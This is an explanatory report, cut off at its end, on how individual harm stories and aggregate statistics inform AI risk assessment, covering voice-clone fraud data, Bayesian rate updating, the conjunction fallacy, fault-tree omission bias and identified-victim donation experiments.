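# Individual harm scenarios and aggregate metrics in AI risk assessment

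## What is being compared: scenarios, cases and aggregate figures

AI risk assessment means judging what harm AI systems might do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers do it before they release a model, and regulators do it when they write rules. Both use narratives and numbers. The narratives describe how a particular person came to harm or, step by step, how someone could. The numbers include rates, average losses and probabilities. This report examines when each kind of material improves a judgment and when it distorts one.

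### One fraud, described twice

In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard what sounded like her daughter crying. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car while texting, and that the authorities had taken her phone. A man claiming to be a public defender then asked for $15,000 in bail. Brightwell withdrew the cash and gave it to a "legal courier" who came to her house. The scammers called again and asked for another $30,000, which she did not pay. She believes they used AI to clone her daughter's voice, perhaps from clips on social media. She described the calls to FOX 13 News in *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*.

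The same sort of fraud is also reported as a rate. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 mentioned AI, or about 22 in every thousand. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) reports losses of $893 million in the AI complaints. Investment scams account for $632 million of that, and "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, account for a little over $5 million.

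An assessor can learn from Brightwell's case how the fraud works and where someone could interrupt it, whether at the bank counter, at the front door, or with a call to the daughter's usual number. The totals lack these details, but they show how small a share of the losses this kind of fraud causes. Distress scams account for roughly 0.6% of recorded AI losses, and if every victim lost what Brightwell lost, $5 million would amount to about 330 households in a year. Someone who relied on her story alone to decide how to reduce dollar losses would probably start with the wrong problem.

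The mean loss per AI complaint is about $39,900, but investment complaints raise it considerably. The 4,356 investment complaints average about $145,000, while the other 18,008 average about $14,500. Brightwell's loss is close to the average outside investment fraud and well under half the overall mean.

Both descriptions are less certain than they look. Detectives had not publicly confirmed that the callers used AI. The Independent reported that the call seemed to come from the daughter's number, but FOX 13 reported that the caller explained why the number was different. This discrepancy matters to anyone designing a defence, because a faked familiar number removes the warning that an unfamiliar one gives. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs an AI incident monitor, treats the voice cloning as established. Its entry, *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000*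 (2025), links to nineteen articles about this one event, so an assessor who counted articles would count Brightwell's case nineteen times. One of the articles wrongly places the event in England.

According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, FBI analysts label a complaint as AI-related only when the person complaining mentions AI, so the count depends on what victims notice. AI-labelled investment losses are far below the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall. The gap could mean that many victims do not realise AI was involved, as the FBI concludes, but it could also mean that most of the scams used no AI. Some scams may be wrongly counted as AI-related, since a victim may mistake a human impersonator's voice for an AI-generated one.

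### Cases, scenarios and aggregates

Brightwell's story is a case, meaning an account of harm that happened to a particular person or in a particular event. Without her name, the steps in her story (finding a recording, cloning the voice, inventing an emergency, sending a courier) form a scenario, which is a step-by-step account of how harm could happen, whether or not it has. Some scenarios, like this one, generalise from cases. Others describe events that have never occurred, and people argue about these most.

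An aggregate metric is a figure that summarises many people or events, such as a rate, an average, an expected loss or a probability. The base rate, which is especially important for interpreting a case, is how often an outcome occurs in the whole class to which the case belongs. But every case belongs to many classes, so it has more than one base rate. The FBI's figure of 22 in a thousand is the base rate of AI mentions among complaints. It does not measure the chance that a given American will lose money to a cloned voice, or the chance that such a call succeeds. Estimating the chance of success would require knowing how many people received a call and hung up, and complaints are a poor guide to that.

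A rate also depends on what the assessor counts as an event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of social media, where a single post has a small effect on a user's mental health but many posts together may have a large one. The risk looks negligible if it is measured per post, but may not if it is measured per user.

A study in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics shows how much a failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. The clinics used a large language model to advise clinicians. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but that actively harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful recommendations in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.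 The failure rate is therefore 1%, 7.8%, 4.6% or zero, depending on whether a failure means departing from guidelines, giving harmful advice, having that advice adopted, or harming a patient. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that high average performance obscured the harm in the tail. That criticism applies to the 99% figure but less to aggregates in general, because the 7.8% figure that exposed the problem is also an aggregate.

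### What a story is for

People use narratives for at least three purposes: to discover a hazard, to estimate its likelihood, and to move an audience. A story that is excellent for one of these purposes can be worthless for another.

One case is enough to identify a hazard. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man who spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after ChatGPT reportedly suggested sodium bromide as a substitute for chloride, a component of table salt. The Jerusalem Post reported that his doctors never saw the chat log, so they could not say exactly what advice he received. The missing log hardly matters for identifying the hazard, because a developer can quickly put similar questions to the model.

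Hazards are often first identified through individual cases. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) treat risk identification and risk analysis as separate stages, and observe that most organisations do not systematically enumerate the ways people might misuse their systems. An organisation that has not done this may first learn of a hazard when a patient is harmed.

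The bromide case is of very little use for estimating likelihood, because nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about replacing salt, how many received bad advice, or how many ignored it. Invented scenarios raise a further problem, because their writers choose them for different purposes. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* distinguishes a reference accident scenario, which represents a set of accidents considered likely to occur, from a worst-case scenario, which has the highest physically possible consequence regardless of likelihood. The worst credible scenario falls between the two and is the most damaging one that a reasonable person would believe. It is reasonable to write a worst case to test an emergency plan, but a mistake to read it later as a description of what usually happens.

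Brightwell herself told her story to warn people, and a warning can be worth giving even if the case it describes is not typical. But people rarely use a story only for its original purpose, and a reader may take a warning as an estimate of how common the harm is.

### Risk as a set of triplets

So far narratives and numbers have looked like rivals. In the standard engineering definition of risk they are parts of one object. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that to analyse a risk is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set:

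R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Under this definition, a scenario is a row in a table, and the analyst computes aggregates from the rows. Kaplan and Garrick allow the damage, x, to have several components, such as lives and property, and a fuller entry for Brightwell would record her distress as well as her $15,000.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the triplet to AI, along with the definition of risk in the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51: a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. AI risk models such as the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) build on the same idea.

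The usual way to combine probability and consequence is to multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, defines the expected loss from a single scenario as its probability times its damage, expressed in euros per year if the damage is in euros. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI systems, likewise defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. Kaplan and Garrick thought multiplying was misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, so they preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

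An invented table with three harms shows the difference. The losses are in arbitrary units.

| Harm | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Total | | | 250 |

A and C have the same expected loss, but A is a steady cost that an organisation can budget for, while C happens about once in a thousand years and might destroy the organisation. Losses average 150 in a year without C and exceed 100,000 in a year with it. The total of 250 is correct as an average over a very long run, but it doesn't describe either kind of year well.

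Kaplan and Garrick instead keep the rows separate and ask how often losses reach a given size. Here, losses of at least 1 unit occur about 101 times a year, losses of at least 50 about once a year, and losses of 100,000 once in a thousand years. They call the plot of these points a risk curve, and A and C are now at opposite ends of it.

A single number still has uses. An insurer who covers thousands of independent risks like C can treat each one much like A, because the rare losses average out across the pool. Someone with one budget and several harms to reduce has to rank them somehow. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce a risk curve to one figure, but warn that doing so loses a great deal of information. Kaplan went further in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), writing that risk "is not a number" and that a curve is not big enough to capture it either.

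Kaplan distrusts even the curve because its entries are uncertain, some more than others. An analyst can count events that happen 100 times a year, but has to estimate a frequency of 0.001 a year. Kaplan uses *frequency* for how often something happens in repeated trials and *probability* for a degree of confidence, which is all anyone has for a one-off event. Where a frequency exists but nobody knows it, he recommends assigning probabilities to its possible values. This matters in the table because most of the uncertainty about the total comes from C, the one row that nobody has observed. If C's true frequency is ten times the estimate, the total rises from 250 to 1,150, and if it is a tenth of the estimate, the total falls to 160.

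An analyst working only from records might not have that row. If events of type C occur independently at a constant rate, ten years of records have about a 99% chance of containing none. If they contain none, the recorded average would be near 150, and nothing in the data would suggest that anything was missing.

The table's total also leaves out scenarios nobody listed. Suppose nobody thought of a harm D that would strike once in twenty years and cause a loss of 10,000 units. Its expected loss would be 500 units a year, twice the total in the table. Critics of a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety similarly objected that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover infinitely many possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the objection applies equally to any alternative to a reactor. They also proposed adding an "other" row and estimating it like the rest, using the fact that nothing in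 it has happened yet.

This is a sensible answer, but how much it helps depends on the length of the record. If a harm has frequency φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). For D over three years that is e^(−0.15), or about 86%, so three years without the harm would be likely whether or not D was real. The reactor engineers could pool many years of operation from similar plants. AI developers replace their systems often, and it is unclear how much a year without the harm under one model is evidence about the next.

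### Concern, belief and accuracy

A newspaper reader who finishes Brightwell's story may decide to set up a family password. Whether the story has worked depends on whether the outcome of interest is concern, belief or accuracy. Concern is how much people care about a harm, as shown by the money, time or support they give to preventing it. Belief is what they think is true about the harm, including how likely it is. Accuracy is how close their estimates are to the facts.

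These outcomes do not always occur together. The reader might care more about voice fraud without changing her beliefs about it. She might also come to think it more common, which would make her more accurate if she had underestimated the danger and less accurate if she had not. An experiment that measures donations therefore gives no direct evidence about people's estimates, and an experiment that shows a story changed people's beliefs does not show whether those beliefs became more accurate. The identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to help a known person more than unknown people in equal need, concerns the first outcome. Availability, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, concerns belief. So do violations of the conjunction rule, the rule that a chain of events cannot be more probable than any one event in it.

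Accuracy is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires something to compare the estimate with. Murray and colleagues argue for numbers partly because a forecast that AI will multiply damages by ten is much easier to refute than a forecast that damages will rise "significantly". The usual test for probabilities is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives fifty different events a 20% chance each, about ten of them should happen.

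The test depends on recorded events, though. A single year's records would provide a substantial check on an estimate for harm A. For harm C, even a thousand years of records would have more than a one in three chance of containing no events.

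## How far one case or story should move an estimate

Suppose a developer believes that its AI system seriously harms a user about once in every two million years of use, and a newspaper then reports a confirmed victim. The developer should usually raise its estimate. The size of the increase depends on how much evidence the developer already had, how much people used the system during the period when the case arose, and how the developer learned of the case. The sadness of the story should not affect the estimate, although it may be a good reason to act.

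### The arithmetic of one more case

Bayes' rule shows how much a confirmed case reveals about the rate of a harm, beyond the fact that the harm is possible. An assessor starts with a prior, meaning an estimate held before the new evidence arrives, and revises it according to how well each possible rate would have predicted that evidence. If events occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the rate. The prior then works like a record of *a* events in *b* units of use. After *k* more events in *t* more units, the average of the revised distribution is

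(a + k) / (b + t)

A user-year is one person using the system for one year. Suppose an assessor's prior is equivalent to 2 events in 4 million user-years, or 0.5 per million. One more event in another 1 million user-years raises the estimate to 3 events in 5 million, or 0.6 per million. An assessor who knew less might start from the same rate but with a prior equivalent to only half an event in 1 million user-years, which is allowed because a prior need not be a real count. The same new evidence raises this assessor's estimate to 1.5 events in 2 million, or 0.75 per million.

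| Prior, in user-years | New evidence, in user-years | Rate per million before | Rate per million after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events in 4 million | 1 event in 1 million | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 events in 1 million | 1 event in 1 million | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 events in 4 million | 0 events in 1 million | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 events in 1 million | 0 events in 1 million | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 events in 4 million | 1 event in 5 million | 0.5 | 0.33 |

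In the last row, the estimate falls even though there was a real victim, because the prior implied 2.5 cases in 5 million user-years and only one occurred. Newspapers report the case but not the millions of uneventful years, so their readers can't make this adjustment.

The case also changes the range of plausible rates. With the prior of 2 events in 4 million, the assessor is 95% sure the rate is between about 0.06 and 1.39 per million before the first update in the table, and between about 0.12 and 1.44 after it. The bottom of the range doubles and the top hardly moves, so one case is mostly evidence against very low rates.

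A first case can move an estimate far more than a second. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a harm is impossible, and otherwise holds the prior of 2 events in 4 million user-years. The overall estimate is 0.25 per million. One confirmed case in a million user-years raises it to 0.6, because the case shows that the harm is possible. Another case in the next million raises it only to 0.67.

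All of this assumes a constant rate, but the rate may change when a developer replaces a model. The more of its old record the developer discards at that point, the more each new case should move the estimate.

### When nothing has happened yet

Developers often have no cases of a harm, only trials in which it did not occur. If a harm has probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* trials without an event is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

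A tester who runs 3,000 conversations without a harmful reply cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of about one harmful reply per thousand conversations. If users then hold a million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 harmful replies a day. The bound also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test, so it may not hold if real users ask questions that the tester never thought of.

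The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. A million user-years without a case gives an upper bound of 3 per million, six times the developer's starting estimate in the example above. The developer should still lower its estimate, to 0.4 or 0.25 per million depending on the prior.

One harmful reply among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%. Going from zero cases to one probably feels like a bigger change than that to the people running the test, and it should if they had thought the harm was impossible.

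### How the case came to light

The calculations so far are for an assessor who watched a fixed amount of use and counted every event in it. Someone who reads about a case in the news has not done this.

Suppose an assessor thinks a harm is equally likely to affect an average of 5 or 50 people a year, and reporters find each case with a probability of one half. The chance of at least one news story in a year is then about 92% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher one. Because a story is very likely at either rate, its appearance should raise the assessor's probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 52%. If the assessor had instead picked one user at random and found a victim, that probability would have risen to about 91%, because a random user is ten times as likely to be a victim at the higher rate.

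Counting news stories is a less reliable way to estimate how common a harm is because reporters don't choose cases evenly. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues compared US death rates with a year of deaths reported in a newspaper. The newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, though homicide was 23% less common than suicide. Estimating the ratio of homicides to suicides from this coverage would have overstated it more than twelvefold. Diabetes killed about 39,000 Americans a year, but the newspaper reported no deaths from it.

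Selection can also distort the exposure figure, *t* in the formula. Suppose forty similar products have a million user-years each, and one is in the news because it harmed somebody. An assessor who looks only at that product counts one event in 1 million user-years and estimates 0.6 per million. If all forty share the same rate and the others had no cases, the right exposure is 40 million user-years, and the estimate drops to 3 events in 44 million, or about 0.07 per million.

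Under-reporting, by contrast, means that one known case should raise the estimate more. If only one case in ten comes to light, a million user-years gives the same chance of learning about a case as 100,000 would with full reporting. One known case should then raise the estimate to 0.73 instead of 0.6, provided the earlier record was complete. An assessor who knows neither the reporting rate nor the number of products in the background can defend almost any figure between 0.07 and 0.73 from the same case.

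### Examples that come easily to mind

People seldom do this arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often rely on ease of recall instead. This usually works because common things are generally easier to recall, but ease of recall also depends on factors unrelated to frequency.

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard lists with the sexes reversed. People who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The numbers of men and women differed by only one, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for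 its size.

An experiment with letters produced a bigger error. Tversky and Kahneman chose K, L, N, R and V because each occurs more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. People think of words much more easily by their first letter, and 105 of 152 participants judged the first position more common for most of the five letters. For each letter, the median estimate was that it came first twice as often as third. In a related version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

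Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They first gave each person one accurate figure, telling some that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the rest that electrocution killed 1,000. People given the larger figure made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, so the estimates partly depended on which figure people were given.

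People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Those who started from the motor vehicle figure put botulism at 379 deaths a year, when the true figure was 2, and heart disease at 25,900, when it was 738,000. Some of this flattening is reasonable for people with little information. The gamma calculation also pulls an estimate towards the prior when there is little data, and someone who knows nothing about botulism might reasonably guess that its death toll is similar to that of other causes.

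The other, better-known pattern is that, at a given true frequency, people gave higher figures for dramatic causes of death such as tornadoes and floods than for quiet ones such as asthma. They thought floods killed more people than asthma, which was nine times as deadly. But "overestimated" here often means high relative to the general trend of the answers. The same people put homicide at 8,441 deaths a year, less than half the true figure of 18,860, and homicide still counts as overestimated because they underestimated other common causes by even more. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspaper coverage contributed to these biases. In a further experiment they warned people about the biases, but the estimates did not improve.

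The suspicion that newspaper coverage leads people to overestimate dramatic deaths has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later data sets from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three. People overestimated them only in the original American data, where the evidence favoured an overestimation effect by about eight to one. The German and Swiss data favoured no effect, and so did the three sets combined, by between five and seven to one. The best predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew.

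Pachur's analysis compares rankings, so it cannot detect an error like the one about botulism if people still rank botulism near the bottom. It also concerns beliefs about frequency, so news coverage may still affect how worried people are. People seem able to judge how common familiar diseases are by thinking of people they know rather than relying on the news, but it is less clear how they judge a new kind of harm when they know nobody who has suffered it.

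An invented scenario can raise a reader's estimate of how likely an event is without containing any evidence that it will happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students came to think the win they had imagined was more likely. Earlier experimenters had asked people to explain an event, which might have given them new reasons to expect it. Carroll wanted to show that ease of imagining was enough to raise expectations. Later experiments found the same effect when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested, and repetition can strengthen it.

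Imagination can also make people take a small probability seriously. In experiments reported in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered a defendant whose DNA matched a sample from a murder scene and who said the match was a coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. Giving it more weight improves the judgment of a juror inclined to treat a match as proof of guilt.

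### Detail and the conjunction rule

Scenarios about AI risk usually have several steps, and under the conjunction rule, adding a step can never make the whole scenario more likely. Its probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If a scenario has six steps and each is 80% likely on that basis, the whole scenario is about 26% likely. A reader who finds every step convincing may come away with an impression closer to 80%. Small disagreements about the steps also change the result considerably. With steps that are 90% likely, the scenario would be about 53% likely, and with steps that are 70% likely, about 12%.

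Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it when the details fit together well. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. When 142 students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

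They also tested professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States, and gave an average of 0.47%. The suspension was easier to believe when the invasion supplied a reason for it.

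Some psychologists doubt that the Linda result is an error of reasoning. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, re-examined four of the 1983 problems and asked how people had understood them. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" may reasonably take the shorter statement to mean that she is not a feminist, and in that case judging the longer statement more likely does not violate the conjunction rule.

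This explanation fits Linda better than it fits the forecasters. As *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to exclude an invasion. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* discusses a version of the Linda problem with the same design. The 86 participants ranked five statements by probability, and each list contained either the bank teller or the feminist bank teller. The feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is most likely. No participant contradicted themselves, because nobody ranked both. People reading a risk scenario are usually in the same position, since they see the detailed version and never the plain one.

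Gigerenzer (1991) objected on different grounds, arguing that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. On a strict frequency view, probability applies only to repeated events, so it does not apply to a single case like Linda's. Even if one rejects that view, the wording of the question matters a great deal. Tversky and Kahneman had asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65% gave a higher percentage for the second group. When the question instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only about 25% gave a higher number for the second.

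Counting people evidently makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. A panel judging a six-step attack could do the same by imagining 1,000 attempts and writing down how many get past each step. If 80% of the remaining attempts succeed at each step, 262 would complete all six.

### Causes missing from the list

The 26% is the probability of one route to the harm. If there are five independent routes, each with that probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. An assessor who applies the conjunction rule correctly to a single scenario will have a good estimate for that route but may still badly underestimate the overall probability of the harm.

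People are poor at allowing for ways something can go wrong that nobody has shown them. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, for a car that will not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and all other problems. Experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 such cars belonged in each branch.

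Other mechanics received a tree without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. They should have counted failures from those causes under "all other problems". Mechanics with the full tree attributed 44% of failures to causes outside the battery, fuel system and engine, but those with the shortened tree attributed only 22% to such causes. Their experience repairing cars did not prevent this error, and students made it too.

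These results suggest that people who add Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row to a list of scenarios will underestimate it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same underestimation and tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. If the last explanation is right, readers of an official list of AI hazards may also assume that it includes everything important.

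Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

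Breaking a description into its parts usually increases its total support. Suppose a named cause and "something else" each have a support of 2, so each gets 50%. If "something else" is replaced by three specific causes whose supports add up to 4, their combined share is 67% and the named cause falls to 33%, even though nothing about the world has changed.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested whether naming more diagnoses changes doctors' probability estimates. At Stanford, 59 physicians read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put 50% on "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% in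 the first group and 16% in the second.

A rise like this could correct the estimate or inflate it. It corrects the estimate if the list reminds people of real causes they had forgotten, as a full fault tree reminds mechanics of the ignition. The Stanford result also looks like a correction, since a doctor who forgets appendicitis has made a mistake. But the patient was hypothetical, so nobody can check whether 69% was closer to the truth than 50%.

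Another experiment by the same researchers provided a better check. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, so the estimates should sum to 100%, but they sum to 164%. All four were above the published rates. The doctors already knew that a patient might live for five years, so naming an outcome inflated its estimate just by drawing attention to it.

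The excess disappears when there are only two outcomes. One group of medical students gave a patient a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay, and a separate group gave the same patient a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people overestimate the probability of whatever the question spells out, and recommended comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. A panel that lists eight ways an AI system could help an attacker should therefore be just as specific about the ways the attempt could fail.

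Listing specific possibilities also changes decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient on steroids with fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named several more serious conditions. The experiment could not show whether the extra scans would have caught a dangerous infection or wasted money.

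Suppose a panel gives a harm a 10% chance overall, and later gives five separate routes to it 4% each. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18%, which contradicts the first estimate. The panel should first check whether the routes overlap, since one incident described in two ways would count twice. Then it can ask which routes its members had in mind when they said 10%. If they had overlooked two of the five, the higher figure is more reliable, but if they had considered all five, the increase probably comes from the extra attention given to each route. Tversky and Koehler found that such discrepancies were smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so asking for counts would also help.

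Dividing the four Tel Aviv estimates by 1.64 would make them sum to 100% and lower the estimated chance of dying in hospital from 14% to about 8.5%. The rescaled figures would be accurate only if the doctors had inflated every outcome in the same proportion, and checking that would require hospital records.

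## Identified and statistical victims: the experiments and the ethics

A story can change how much someone would pay to reduce a risk without changing her estimate of it. Psychologists have studied this mainly through charitable donations. They show some people an identified victim, such as a named child, and others a description of statistical victims, such as the millions of people short of food in a region. Early experiments found that people gave much more to the identified child, but larger ones have mostly found little or no difference. Philosophers disagree about whether preferring to help identified victims would be a mistake.

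### Where the idea came from

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction in his 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, people will swamp the post office with small donations. But if a state's hospitals get slightly worse for lack of tax revenue and a few more patients die, hardly anyone will donate.

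Schelling's two cases differ in several ways. The girl is easy to picture, she will certainly die without the money, she is already ill when donors hear of her, and she is the only person the appeal is about. In 1997 Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tested these differences separately and found clear support only for the last. People cared more about saving lives when those lives made up a larger share of the group in danger, and an identified victim makes up the whole of her group.

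Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether people give more to an identified victim even when they know almost nothing else about the victim. In a game, some participants kept their starting money and others lost it. Those who kept theirs could give some to a loser whom they knew only by a number. They gave more if the experimenters had already drawn the number than if the draw was still to come. The same pattern appeared in an appeal for Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. People gave more when they read that the charity "has" selected a family for a new house than when they read that it "will" select one, though neither group learned which family it was.

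### A hungry child and a list of figures

The appeals in the best-known experiments contained much more than a number. For *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people sitting alone in a Pennsylvania student centre $5 in one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give any part of the $5 to Save the Children. One version had a photograph and short description of a little girl. The other gave figures on hunger in Africa. According to extracts in Stanford GSB (2007), the girl was called Rokia, and the figures included more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food immediately.

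Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a toddler who fell down a well in Texas and attracted over $700,000 in donations.

Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 to the girl and $1.17 in response to the figures. After the lesson, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson narrowed the gap almost entirely by reducing donations to the girl, while donations in response to the figures rose by only nine cents.

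The lesson may have sounded like a criticism of people who give to individuals. Small and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which some participants read instead that people react less to statistics, and concluded that the wording did not explain the result. In a third experiment, they showed the statistics beside the child's story, and The Psychologist reported that this also lowered gifts to the child. In a fourth, they put some people in a calculating frame of mind before asking for money, which again reduced gifts to the child without increasing gifts to statistical victims.

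These experiments have two weaknesses. People who saw Rokia's letter read that a gift would change her life for the better, while people who saw the statistical appeal read about enormous needs but not about what a dollar would do to meet them. Some of the gap in giving may therefore reflect beliefs about whether the money would help. The evidence that sympathy caused the gap is also weak. In the first experiment, people's ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between the two appeals. Feelings and gifts were more closely related among people who saw Rokia and had no lesson (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). Small and colleagues called this "at least suggestive" of a particular link between feeling and giving when the victim is identifiable, but a correlation does not show that the feelings caused the gifts.

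### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether identification works for groups as well as individuals. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless a hospital raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same for one child as for eight, and it would save either all eight or none. Saving the group therefore also meant saving 100% of it, which rules out Jenni and Loewenstein's explanation. The students stated how much they would give, in shekels:

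| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Students said they would give more to a single child when the child was identified, but identification made no difference for a group of eight. When the children were fully identified, students offered about 15 times as much per child for one child as for eight. But the answers varied widely. Students who learned one child's age and name offered an average of 73 shekels, with a standard deviation of 123, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of any other group that read about one child.

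Kogut and Ritov collected real contributions in a second paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*. People again gave more to a single identified victim than to a group when they saw only one appeal, but the preference reversed when they compared the two side by side. The reversal suggests that many donors would not defend the preference if someone pointed it out to them.

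Other psychologists concluded that sympathy fades as numbers grow, a pattern often called psychic numbing. In *Compassion Fade*, Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues reported that the decline may begin with the second endangered life. They reversed it by describing several people as a single unit, so the number of people was probably not the whole cause. A related claim, from 1997, is that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiments behind that claim and asked whether large numbers numb people or sensitize them.

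Numbing, in which sympathy falls as the number of victims rises, is easy to confuse with insensitivity to numbers. A donor who gives $3 for one child and $3 for eight is ignoring the number. That is also hard to defend if every child matters equally, but a charity would gain nothing by hiding the scale of a disaster from her.

### Larger samples

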